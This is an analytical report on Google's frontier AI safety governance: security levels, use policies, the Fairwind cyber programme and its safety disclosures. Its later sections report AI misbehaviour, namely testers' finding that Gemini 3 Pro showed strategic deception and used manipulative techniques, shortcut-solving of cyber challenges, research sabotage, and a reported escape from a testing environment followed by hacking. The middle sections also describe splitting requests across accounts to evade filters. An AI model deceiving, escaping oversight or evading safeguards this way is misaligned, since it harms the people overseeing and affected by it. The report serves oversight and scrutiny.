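Google has good reasons to keep the details of its defences secret. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share everything, but also warns against leaving security entirely to internal judgement when a failure would harm the wider public. Google could publish the security level it believes it has reached, and whether an outside reviewer agreed, without giving attackers much help. The reviewer could draw on NIST SP 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive government information that is included in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

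RAND lists Google, alongside Microsoft and American intelligence agencies, among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, so Google's reputation for security does not guarantee that its model weights are safe.

### When Google can accept weaker security

The recommended levels are not strict requirements. Google can continue to develop or release a model at a CCL with weaker security if staff judge the existing protection adequate, or if the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It can also adjust a recommendation when its understanding of the risk changes.

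#### Parity with other developers

Google's example of adequate security is a level that matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. The reasoning is that a thief will go to the least secure company, so extra protection at Google prevents little harm if an equivalent model is easy to steal elsewhere. Strict controls also slow down researchers who work with the weights every day.

This argument is sound only if the models are equivalent, and Google's model might be better at something the tests did not measure. Security is also hard to compare in practice, because other companies keep the details of theirs as private as Google does. Google may learn something through industry forums, but outsiders could not check a claim that its security matches that of other companies.

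The conditions for lowering a security recommendation have become easier to meet. Under version 2.0, Google could lower a recommendation if its model was no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. Since version 3.0, the comparison has been with public models that have weaker security. Google no longer needs some evidence that the abilities are not doing great harm, so it could lower its security even if criminals were already using the public model, on the grounds that the harm had already happened.

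#### Open release

A company can no longer protect a model's weights once it publishes them, so it makes sense that the security levels do not apply to open releases. The important decision is whether to publish. Before publishing a model at a misuse CCL, Google would still have to conclude that its deployment safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That would be hard for an open model, because users could remove most of the safeguards. Google could more easily justify the release if similar models were already public, so the comparison with rivals matters here too.

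#### Dependence on the rest of the industry

Google argues that its recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them" and are of limited use to society otherwise. For SL4, it writes that the field as a whole "must" adopt the level. Read strictly, this proposes SL4 to the industry without committing Google to adopt it alone.

Google is right that one careful company cannot keep a dangerous ability from criminals if others let it leak. Its claim that unilateral security has little value is less convincing. A company with a clear lead may for a time be the only one a thief could steal a particular ability from, and its precautions matter most then. Strong security also takes time to build, as Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025, so a company that waits for its rivals may not be ready when a model needs it.

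The opposite objection is that even SL4 is too low. Google warns that the theft of a model able to automate AI research fully "could be catastrophic". Such a model would be an obvious priority for a powerful state, and only SL5 is expected to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable institutions. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to give American companies the option of reaching SL5, with work on hardware, software, staff and buildings. His proposal partly supports Google's position, since it implies that companies would need government help to reach SL5. But Google could name SL5 as the goal for its most dangerous threshold, just as it now names SL4 while insisting that the whole field must adopt it.

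## Rules on use and content: the Prohibited Use Policy and the Gemini guidelines

Someone who wants to misuse a Gemini model usually doesn't need to steal its weights, because they can use the app or the API like any other customer. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy limits what customers may do, and the company's guidelines for the Gemini app describe what the app should not produce. Google enforces both with filters, monitoring and account restrictions. Neither document contains a capability threshold, but the Frontier Safety Framework's safeguards against misuse depend on the same tools.

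### The Prohibited Use Policy

Google published the policy in March 2023, shortly before it added generative AI to Gmail and Docs. 9to5Google's *Google publishes its Generative AI ‘prohibited use policy’ and other terms* (2023) listed bans on dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, on content intended to mislead, and on sexually explicit content. The current version, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dates from 17 December 2024 and has four headings:

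- Dangerous or illegal activities. The examples include child sexual abuse, terrorism, self-harm, tracking people without their consent, and instructions for making illegal or regulated substances. Users also may not let a model make decisions that seriously harm someone's rights, in areas such as employment or healthcare, without human supervision.
- Compromising security. This covers spam, phishing, malware, attacks on infrastructure, and attempts to get around safety filters.
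- Sexually explicit, violent, hateful or harmful activities, including harassment.
- Misinformation and misrepresentation. Most of these bans apply only if the user intends to deceive, for instance by impersonating a real person or passing off generated text as entirely human work.

Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. The last ground resembles the test in the AI Principles but is slightly easier to meet, because the benefits need not "substantially" outweigh the harm. The policy does not explain how a user could ask for an exception.

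Google announced the December 2024 version in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* and said it contained no new policies and no change in enforcement. The company had simplified the language and explicitly named some conduct, such as phishing and non-consensual intimate imagery. But at least one ban became wider on paper. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) prohibited instructions for making "illegal substances", and the current text has "illegal or regulated substances". The change could matter because many dangerous materials are legal to hold with a licence. In August 2026 the policy was still dated December 2024.

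### Who must follow the policy, and the penalties

The policy applies to anyone who uses a Google product that refers to it. Google's 2023 *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* required consumers to follow the policy and be at least 18, and prohibited them from using the services to develop machine-learning models. Developers accept the policy by using the Gemini API, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page.

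According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse, including attempts, so a user can break the policy even if the model refuses to answer. Once Google has confirmed a breach, it notifies the user in the product or by email. After repeated breaches, Google may restrict the person's use of its generative AI products or their whole Google account. Restricting the account could be a severe penalty for someone who keeps their email and documents there. Users can appeal through a link in the notice.

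Google's Trust and Safety team scans API traffic for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. If a developer's project keeps showing suspicious activity, staff may investigate. The offending request might come from a developer's customer who has never dealt with Google, so in practice the developer bears the consequences. This gives developers a reason to monitor their users, though a small developer may have little ability to do so.

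### The Gemini policy guidelines

The Gemini guidelines describe the app's output and set no rules for users. Google had published them by July 2024, when Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported on them. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* has six headings: threats to child safety, dangerous activities, violence and gore, harmful factual inaccuracies, harassment and discrimination, and sexually explicit material. The 2024 edition opens with nearly the same words as the current one.

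The guidelines and the use policy overlap only partly. Under the guidelines, Gemini should avoid gratuitous violence even in fiction, and it should not give medical information that contradicts established consensus. The use policy covers health claims only when someone uses them to deceive, which makes sense because a user who receives a wrong medical answer has done nothing wrong. The guidelines, however, do not mention malware or phishing. Google still trains its models to refuse harmful cyber requests, so the app's behaviour goes beyond the published list.

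Google also gave examples of how Gemini should handle difficult questions. According to Axios, if someone asks how to take part in the Tide Pod challenge, an internet craze for eating laundry capsules, Gemini should explain the craze but not give instructions. If someone asks whom to vote for in the American presidential election, Gemini should decline to answer and refer them to Google's search engine.

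Google presents the guidelines as an aspiration. It explains that language models are probabilistic, so they can give different answers to the same question, and that Gemini "may sometimes produce content that violates our guidelines". Users can report such content. Google also considers context, including educational and artistic purposes. This is a candid account of how the technology works, but it makes it hard to hold Google to the guidelines, since a single bad answer does not show that the company has broken a promise. Users, by contrast, have accepted a contract and can lose their accounts for breaking it.

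### How the rules reach the model

The content rules reach the model through the layers of protection that Google described for Gemini 4 Argon. thezvi, working from Argon's safety report, gives more detail on the methods:

1. In training, Google gives the model examples of good answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning, and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. A ban on weapons guides can in this way become a set of sample requests with suitable refusals.
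2. Before release, staff test the model against the content policies. Argon did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at not producing child sexual abuse material and other forbidden content. Argon's model card also has a rule against medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, which closely matches the app's guidelines.
3. The filters that run while the model is answering include YARA rules, a format that security analysts use to identify malware. Embedding classifiers compare the meaning of a text with that of known examples. Prompted classifiers are language models with written instructions about what to flag, so Google can change what they look for without training them again.

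Google also studies attackers. Its *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma* refers to a February 2026 report on how hostile groups use AI tools and how Google and Google DeepMind responded.

The safeguards against misuse that Google DeepMind lists in the framework are much the same. When it announced version 3.0, it said that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL), as part of standard development. A model that reaches the CBRN or cyber CCL should therefore already have refusals, filters and monitoring. The framework also requires Google DeepMind to show that they are good enough.

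That is a much harder standard to meet. Stopping 99 of every 100 requests would be a good result for insults or explicit stories. But if Google's safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, an attacker who could try 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt were independent. If Google closed the account after five attempts, the chance would fall to about 5%.

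These figures are only illustrative, and a real attacker would learn from each refusal or open a new account. But they show why staff applying the framework have to judge refusals, monitoring and account closures together. On the help page, Google mentions restrictions only after "repeated violations", which would be too slow to stop someone trying to make a biological weapon. Google can presumably act sooner, but it does not promise to on that page.

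### A request for help with a pathogen

Suppose a user asks the Gemini app how to grow a dangerous pathogen and spread it in a city.

The user has almost certainly broken the Prohibited Use Policy, although the policy mentions neither pathogens nor weapons. Google could rely on the bans on facilitating terrorism, violence and illegal activities. It could also rely on the ban on instructions for making regulated substances, since laboratories may lawfully keep many pathogens under licence, although a living organism is not obviously a "substance". Google would probably send the user a notice or restrict the account. A vaccine researcher who asked how the same pathogen grows might have a scientific purpose that Google accepts, but Google would have to infer that purpose from the wording of the request and earlier activity on the account.

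The app should refuse to give the instructions, because the guidelines count "guides for building weapons" among dangerous activities. If Gemini treated the request as it treats the laundry capsules, it could still explain what the disease is and how doctors treat it, without saying how to produce or spread it. The user's intentions matter less under the guidelines than under the use policy, because a working weapon guide is a bad answer whoever receives it.

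Under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's staff assess the model before release rather than this request. They ask whether the model, without safeguards, would give people with low to medium resources enough extra help with such an attack to cause severe harm. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described estimating the additional harm that could result if a relevant threat actor received this help in a given scenario. An attack involves many steps, from obtaining the organism to spreading it, and one answer usually makes little difference. Staff therefore have to consider what the model could contribute over weeks of questions, compared with what the attacker could manage without generative AI.

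If the model has reached the CCL, Google needs a safety case and approval from its governance function before releasing it. Refusing this one request would not change that, although how reliably the model refuses such requests would be an important part of the safety case.

### Why content rules and capability thresholds can disagree

A model can satisfy the content rules and still cross a CCL, because a CCL describes what the model could do without safeguards. A model that refused every request about weapons would have perfect results in content tests, but it would still have the knowledge. Argon is a partial example. It produced less forbidden content than its predecessor, but the biological information it could give meant that Google could not rule out that it was approaching the CBRN CCL.

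An attacker could also split a project into questions that each look like university coursework. Every answer might comply with the guidelines while the answers together gave substantial help. A filter that reads one message at a time would miss this. Monitoring an account over a longer period might catch it, but not if the attacker spread the questions across several accounts or several companies' models.

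More often, a model breaches the guidelines without coming near a CCL, for example by writing pornography, dehumanising an ethnic group or explaining where to buy illegal drugs. A weak model also breaches them if it repeats instructions for a simple weapon from a public website. That answer is dangerous enough to block, but it adds little to what the user could already find, and the likely harm is smaller than the harms the framework covers.

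Google therefore needs two kinds of test. Staff have to test the version that customers will use to see whether it follows the content rules, and they have to test the model without safeguards to find out what it can do. If they tested only the customer version, they could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Google ran some cybersecurity tests of Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon's successor, without guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

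Google also has to avoid blocking too much. The Indian Express reports that Google wants Argon to refuse harmful CBRN and cyber requests while preserving legitimate research that could also be used for harm. A filter that blocked most microbiology questions would be useless to many biologists. According to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026), Google plans to give 10,000 scientists six months of free access to the highest tier of its coding tool Antigravity, and says Argon has helped to develop new enzymes. For ordinary accounts, Google has to tell a biologist from an attacker mainly by what they type, though in cybersecurity it also has a programme that checks who the users are.

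### The Fairwind Program

Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with more than 650 partners. It began with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in security, and CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws in software. Google gives priority to three groups:

- governments and national cybersecurity authorities
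- operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, telecommunications companies, energy suppliers and banks
- technology companies whose software many others depend on

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page lists the conditions for joining. An organisation must be a Google Cloud customer and apply through its account team. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners must identify each user individually and use login methods that resist phishing. They may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams, must track what those employees do, and may not share or resell access. Partners may analyse malware, take software apart to see how it works, and simulate attacks with permission, all for defence or academic research. Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores*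 adds that they may not create malware.

Google went further with Argon, whose version for trusted defenders has no cyber guardrails. Hindustan Times quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying this lets defenders use the model's full defensive abilities. The exception is limited to cyber, so a Fairwind partner who asked for help with a pathogen should get the same refusal as anyone else.

#### Fairwind and the use policy

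Some of what partners do would breach the use policy on a strict reading. A security team that simulates an attack might ask the model to write a phishing email to test colleagues, and the policy forbids content that facilitates phishing. The exceptions for scientific purposes and public benefit could cover this. It is also hard to argue that a test the owner requested "compromises" anyone's security. The ban on getting around safety filters doesn't prevent this work, because Google itself removed the filters.

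The ban on creating malware is harder to apply because testers often write code that exploits a flaw to prove it is real. Wiz, Google's cloud security business, found Argon better than 3.8 Flash Cyber at producing such evidence, according to Help Net Security. Similar code could serve as a demonstration in a report or as part of an attack, and the difference is mostly who has it and what they do next. Google addresses this through background checks and contracts, since a filter that reads only the code could not distinguish the two uses.

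#### Fairwind and the framework

The framework leaves the choice of safeguards to Google, so removing the cyber filters does not in itself break it. Fairwind relies heavily on user verification, one of the listed options. Google's staff would still have to judge whether verification reduces the risk enough for a model that might be approaching the cyber CCL.

It probably helps, because partners have reputations and contracts to lose, and each employee logs in under their own name. A hospital's security team is also an unlikely source of a major cyber attack. But Google checks the organisation and leaves the partner to track its employees. If a criminal took over an employee's computer while it was logged in, the phishing-resistant login would not help, and no cyber filter would refuse the criminal's requests. This risk grows with the number of partners, so the framework's reasoning about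 small private releases becomes weaker as Google expands the programme.

Fairwind's published conditions are for partner organisations, so Google's own teams use the same version of Argon under the company's general controls over staff.

The main argument for the programme is that defenders need time to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Flynn calls this time an "adaptation window". For Argon it lasted about two weeks, until Google opened the model to paying API customers and subscribers on 13 October. Flynn wrote that partners could produce verified repairs in minutes instead of weeks, but they still have to install them. Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, and Google did not disclose whether anyone had fixed it.

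The public version of Argon has cyber guardrails, so defenders kept some advantage after 13 October. How long the advantage lasts depends on how well the guardrails hold and how soon other developers release equally capable models without them.

Google is repeating the approach with Carbon. It plans to extend access to more Fairwind partners but had set no date for a general release by the end of October. Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can work out how to exploit a flaw. Defenders need that skill to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers can use it directly.

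### Consumers, Cloud customers and governments

The same model can come with quite different terms, depending on the customer:

| Customer | Rules on use | Cyber guardrails on Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app user | Prohibited Use Policy and Google's terms of service | On |
| Gemini API developer | Prohibited Use Policy and Gemini API Additional Terms of Service | On |
| Google Cloud customer outside Fairwind | The customer's Cloud agreement | On |
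| Fairwind partner | Fairwind terms, limited to defence and research | Off for trusted defenders |
| US Department of Defense, classified work | Unpublished contract, reportedly "any lawful government purpose" | Google adjusts safety filters on request |

Cloud customers outside Fairwind can still use CodeMender, but with publicly available models that are less specialised. The larger differences are between government customers. A national cybersecurity agency in Fairwind may use Google's models only for defence and research and must track what its employees do with them. According to press reports, the Pentagon's classified agreement includes neither requirement.

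The contrast between Google's consumer rules and its Pentagon agreement is clearest on surveillance. The Prohibited Use Policy bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and a consumer who used Gemini for this could lose their account. The Pentagon agreement reportedly has only a "not intended for" clause on domestic mass surveillance, and Google has no veto to enforce it.

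## What Google publishes about its safety work

Google is more open about its safety work than about its classified agreement with the Pentagon, whose terms outsiders know only from press reports. Every year it publishes a progress report on its AI Principles. It also publishes model cards and, for its strongest models, separate safety reports. The Frontier Safety Framework has a short section on what Google would tell governments about a dangerous model.

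### The annual progress reports

Google published the first progress report in 2019, a year after the principles. The early editions contained some news about the review process, such as the central team's move to the compliance office.

The two latest editions, from February 2025 and February 2026, have less of this. The 2025 edition does not mention that Google broke up the central team in early 2024. Laurie Richardson, vice president of trust and safety, signed the forewords to both editions. Most of the old team had moved to her group.

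| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 pages | 16 pages |
| Structure | Four functions from an American government framework | Seven layers of Google's own, followed by case studies |
| Content red-team exercises | More than 150, no period given | More than 350 in 2025 |
| Frontier Safety Framework | One short paragraph | One page, on Gemini 3 |
| Named outside testers of frontier models | None | Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode, UK AI Security Institute |
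| Pages mainly about benefits | None | Four |
| Refused launches | None reported | None reported |

The American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A reader who knows it can compare Google's account with an outside list of good practice. In the 2026 edition, Google no longer mentions NIST or the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and has dropped the page of headline results.

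#### Red-team exercises

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team looks for ways to make the company's products produce harmful material, such as sexual content involving children. Google (2025) counted more than 150 exercises, which could be the total since the team began or the count for one year. A year later, Google counted more than 350 for 2025 alone. The team clearly ran more exercises, but it is hard to say how many more without knowing what period the first figure covers.

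Google does not define an exercise, so one could take an afternoon or a month. It also does not disclose how many flaws the team found or how many it fixed before launch. The exercises mostly concern ordinary content harms, so readers would learn little about the severe risks the framework covers even from a precise count.

#### Frontier risk

In the 2025 edition, Google presented the framework as preparation for "more powerful future AI models". It also said it had tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for offensive cyber abilities, persuasion and self-proliferation (the ability to spread copies of itself), but gave no results.

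The 2026 edition has a case study on Gemini 3, in which Google explains critical capability levels (CCLs) and claims that the model went through the company's most comprehensive safety evaluations so far. The case study reports progress on sycophancy, prompt injection and cyber misuse. It leaves out two findings from the framework report Google had published three months earlier: Gemini 3 Pro had met the alert threshold for cyber attacks, and outside testers had found it prone to strategic deception in some circumstances. Google links to the report, but someone who read only the annual summary would learn that protection against cyber misuse had improved but not that the model's cyber ability had reached a warning level.

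Google also writes that outside scrutiny "validates" that its models adhere to the framework's safety practices. This overstates what outside testing can show. Testers such as Apollo Research examine what a model can do and how it behaves, which doesn't tell them whether Google followed its own procedures, for example whether the right body approved a release.

#### Benefits

Four of the 16 pages in the 2026 edition are about scientific tools, flood forecasts and eye disease. Google justifies this by arguing that responsibility "goes beyond safeguards" and includes using AI to benefit society. The argument fits the current principles, which begin with "bold innovation".

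The figures on benefits are more detailed than those on safety. Google reports nearly a million screenings for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. In Nigeria, cash payments based on its flood forecasts helped more than 3,250 households to evacuate and protect their belongings, and food insecurity fell by 90%. Some of the figures are unclear. Google writes in the foreword that its flood forecasts serve 700 million people, and on a later page that they cover events affecting more than two billion. The two numbers may measure different things, but Google does not explain the difference.

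Google gives no example of weighing benefits against risks, the main test in its principles. The 2025 edition came closer with AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. Google consulted more than 50 outside experts on the model's benefits and biosecurity risks and compared it with tools scientists already had. A council of senior staff reviewed the assessment, but Google did not publish the risks the experts raised or explain what it changed as a result.

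### What outsiders can check in the annual reports

Some of Google's claims are easy to check. Independent auditors issue the ISO certificates. Anyone can upload a picture to the Gemini app to see whether it carries a SynthID watermark. Security researchers can attack the browser agent and claim a reward if they get past its defences. The figure of more than 300 research papers is harder to confirm, because the 2025 edition lists only 19.

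Claims about decisions are much harder to check. Google wrote that executives assess test results before each launch and that a forum approves model releases, but outsiders see only the products that passed. Neither edition describes a launch that Google refused or delayed for safety reasons, or gives the number of reviews it completed. Google did report in 2018 that it had completed more than 100 reviews.

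Google does seem to refuse some projects, since Turner reports that it stopped bidding for a drone contract after a review. Publishing refusals would help Google show that its reviews are more than a formality. Naming the products could reveal business plans or embarrass a customer, but a yearly count of reviews, refusals and major changes would avoid both problems.

Google's reports also include little about failures. In the 2026 edition, Google states that it publishes model cards, but not that the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came late and drew criticism from politicians. A more serious case came after that edition. According to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. The natural place for Google to address this would be its next progress report,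 which should appear in early 2027 if the company keeps to its usual schedule.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro delay

Google researchers proposed model cards in a 2019 paper. Each card would state a model's purpose, its performance, the data used to develop it and the ethical concerns it raised. Google now compares the cards to nutrition labels. In the 2025 progress report, Google described them as summaries of longer technical reports, which help other developers and policymakers judge a model's safety.

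A month after that report, in March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview without a model card or technical report. It told Fortune on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page model card later that month.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called the information on safety evaluations in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google denied that it had broken any commitments and promised a more detailed technical report once the final version of the model family was fully available.

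#### Whether Google broke its promises

Google had made several relevant promises, all voluntary:

- In 2023 it agreed with the White House that companies' reports on new models should include safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Fortune notes that the duty to report dangerous capabilities applied only as far as disclosure was responsible.
- In October 2023 it committed to a G7 code of conduct, under which developers report publicly on their systems' abilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
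- In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, accused Google of having "effectively ignored" the first and eighth Seoul commitments, both quoted in PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. Under the first, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under the eighth, they explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment.

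The accusation is weak on the first commitment, because Google said it had tested the model before release, and a company can assess risks without publishing the results. It is much stronger on the eighth, under which a company may decide not to involve outsiders but has to explain what it did. Google had not given that explanation when it released the preview.

Google's defence that the documents were not late depended on counting only the final version as a release, not the preview. But people outside the company could already use the preview, so any harm from misuse could have begun then. Version 3.1 of Google's own framework later defined external deployment more broadly, as any release outside Google. The framework requires an assessment before such a release, but not publication.

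#### The lawmakers' letter

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter to Google DeepMind as part of PauseAI's campaign. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes them calling the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitment. They also objected that the first card lacked substantive detail on external evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

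Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments. It added that outside testers, including the UK institute, check its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This answered the question about the institute five months after the release, but Google DeepMind did not say when the institute had tested the model or what it had found. The date matters because a test after the public preview would be of little use for deciding whether to release that preview.

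### Reports on individual models since 2025

Google has since published more about each major model, and sooner.

| Document | Published | Timing | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | April 2025 | Weeks after the public preview | 6 pages |
| Gemini 3 Pro framework report | November 2025 | With the launch | About 18 pages on the risk assessment |
| Gemini 4 Argon model card | Latest version 13 October 2026 | Day of the wider release | 14 pages |
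| Gemini 4 Argon safety report | 13 October 2026 | Day of the wider release, two weeks after the first partners received the model | 217 pages |

Google publishes shorter documents for models released between major versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for details of hardware and software, because the newer model is based on the older one. This avoids repetition, but a reader may need several documents to understand one model.

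#### The Gemini 3 Pro report

The framework report on Gemini 3 Pro shows most clearly how Google turns test results into decisions. For each risk, Google states the critical capability level (CCL), describes the tests and gives a verdict, which was "CCL not reached" in every case. The report uses version 3.0 of the framework, in which misalignment was still an exploratory domain.

| Domain | Main tests | Result | Could an outsider repeat them? |
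|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Exam-style questions, open questions, expert red-teaming | Accurate and occasionally actionable answers, mostly without new or sufficient detail | Partly; some question sets come from other organisations |
| Cyber | 12 hard single-skill challenges; 13 longer simulated attacks | Solved 11 of the 12 and none of the 13 | Hard; Google developed the challenges with a partner |
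| Harmful manipulation | Study of 610 people in the UK | More effective than flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, by running a new study |
| Machine-learning research | Five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work | Well below the alert threshold | Mostly; Google cites the published benchmark |
| Misalignment | 4 stealth and 11 situational awareness challenges | Solved 1 and 3 | Mostly; Google DeepMind researchers published the method |

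In the manipulation study, some participants talked to a chatbot that Google had told to persuade them of a position. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured how far each group's opinions moved and whether people then signed a petition or donated to a cause.

Google reported several unfavorable results for Gemini 3 Pro. The model used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, although Google saw no sign that this made it more effective. In cybersecurity, it solved two of the 11 challenges through shortcuts the designers had not intended. Google's experts counted both as solved because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

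Outsiders would find the tests harder to repeat than Google's staff would, because the public version of a model has safeguards that may lower its scores. The larger problem is that Google publishes the scores without the exact alert thresholds, so readers can't check the company's claim that a score is "substantially below" its threshold.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold, and Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the CCL itself. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. Google then changed its method to focus on expected real-world harm, and under the new method the later Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold. But Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better than Deep Think on a set of questions about cloning DNA.

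Google may well be right, since exam scores are weak evidence that a model could help a real attacker. But a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the new method. Google could have made this clear by also publishing the result under the old method.

#### What the outside testers found

Google summarised the findings of outside testers for each domain, although it did not name them:

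- For chemical and biological threats, the model might save time for people with technical training. It was of little help to others and sometimes made things worse.
- For radiological and nuclear threats, the testers rated the potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.
- The model was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research but did not consistently succeed in complex tasks.
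- It had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

The last finding is the most worrying. Google's experts accepted that the deception could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. That reasoning is reasonable for Gemini 3 Pro, but it would not apply to a later model with the same tendency and better skills. Google later could not rule out that Argon was approaching the stealth threshold.

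Outside testers used a similar but earlier version of the model, and Google judged from its own evaluations that the final version was not materially different.

Google named four testers in the 2026 progress report, but their findings appear in a separate document, so readers can't be certain which tester found what. If each tester published its own summary, readers would not have to rely on Google's.

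#### The Argon report

The Argon report is roughly ten times as long as its predecessor and covers more subjects. Its contents list shows about 15 pages on harmful manipulation. Another section covers specification gaming, in which a model exploits a badly worded goal. In the part on losing control of a model, Google lists the key assumptions behind its conclusions. Critics can challenge these assumptions more easily than a general verdict.

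Google said it had expanded its reporting because models were improving quickly and the risks required "greater transparency and accountability to the public", in a passage that thezvi quotes. The timing limited that accountability, because Google published the 217-page report on the day it opened the model to paying customers, and outside experts could not have read it and raised objections before the wider release. Google could usefully have published it during the two weeks when only cyber defenders had access.

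The verdicts also became less definite. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said it would label a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" if the evidence left room for doubt, and add safeguards accordingly. In its Argon summary, Google instead wrote that it could not rule out the model "approaching" the CCL. The new wording seems to indicate less concern, but Google had not defined it in the earlier report.

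### How independent reviewers use Google's documents

Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argued that a model could not cause severe harm this way if it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. Publishing the argument gives outsiders more to work with than a verdict alone. Google used the same kind of tests for stealth and situational awareness on Gemini 3 Pro.

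*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case with Assurance 2.0, a method for checking whether evidence supports a safety claim. The reviewers found new concerns that materially affected the safety case's scope. They also warn that developers who write their own safety cases face confirmation bias and conflicting incentives, and recommend what information companies should give to reviewers.

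This is good evidence for publishing safety cases, since outsiders could find problems that experts inside the company had not resolved. But the framework does not commit Google to publishing the safety case for any model that reaches a CCL. The paper was a research example, and a safety case for a commercial model could contain details that would help attackers. Google could show such a safety case to outside reviewers in confidence and publish their conclusions.

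The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, compares what companies disclose by scoring developers' answers to specific questions. The center's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, gives the company no points on two questions about training data, one about payments to owners of licensed data and the other about the main sources of new data made by people.

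Google's answer to the second question is relevant to its safety work, though these questions are not about dangerous abilities. The company said it withheld the information "for safety and security reasons". This can be a good reason, since disclosure might show an attacker where to plant harmful material. It is also convenient for Google, because competitors would like the same information. The index scores only what a company discloses, so it can't be used to determine which reason matters more.

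Google says that outside raters take part in red-teaming for the Gemini app but does not name them, according to the MIT AI Agent Index, which collects public information about AI agents.

### What Google would tell governments

The framework's section on disclosure is mainly about governments. If Google believes that a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material" danger to the public, it "aim[s]" to inform the appropriate authorities. The information it shares may include the model's characteristics, the evaluation results and the plans for reducing the risk.

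Several conditions limit this:

- The model must have reached a CCL. An alert threshold or a tracked capability level (TCL) is not enough.
- The risk must be "unmitigated", so Google need not tell anyone about a model whose safeguards it considers adequate.
- Google makes the judgement itself.
- Sharing must help the safety of frontier AI.
- Google may hold back confidential, proprietary or sensitive details.

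The clause does not name any authority or set a deadline. It also states only an "aim", so Google could fail to tell a government without clearly breaking the framework.

The clause would rarely apply to a model that Google had properly released, because the framework does not allow release until the remaining risk is acceptable. It would matter more if Google used a model only internally, if someone stole a model's weights, or if safeguards failed after launch. In the last two cases, a government might need to know within hours. Elsewhere in the framework, Google mentions "reporting of incidents" as part of its monitoring after release, but it gives no procedure for that either.

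Google may have good reasons for the flexible wording, since a detailed report on a dangerous ability is itself sensitive and different countries have different authorities. But Google could make a more precise commitment without publishing anything dangerous. It could promise to inform a named agency within a fixed number of days and agree on the report's contents in confidence.

According to Google's published assessment, Argon had not reached a CCL, so the clause did not apply to it. The American government could still get access to the model before its wider release because Google was taking part in a separate voluntary programme. This gave the authorities more than the framework promises them. Google promises less to other organisations, such as research institutes and rival companies, saying only that it "may also consider" disclosing information to them. The section on disclosure does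 not mention the public.

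## Oversight by Alphabet's board

Alphabet's directors can see documents that Google would not show to governments or the public. They appoint the chief executive and answer to shareholders for how the company handles its most serious risks. But the Frontier Safety Framework gives them no clear role in decisions about frontier models, and the charters of the two committees most concerned with risk do not mention AI.

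### The committees and their charters

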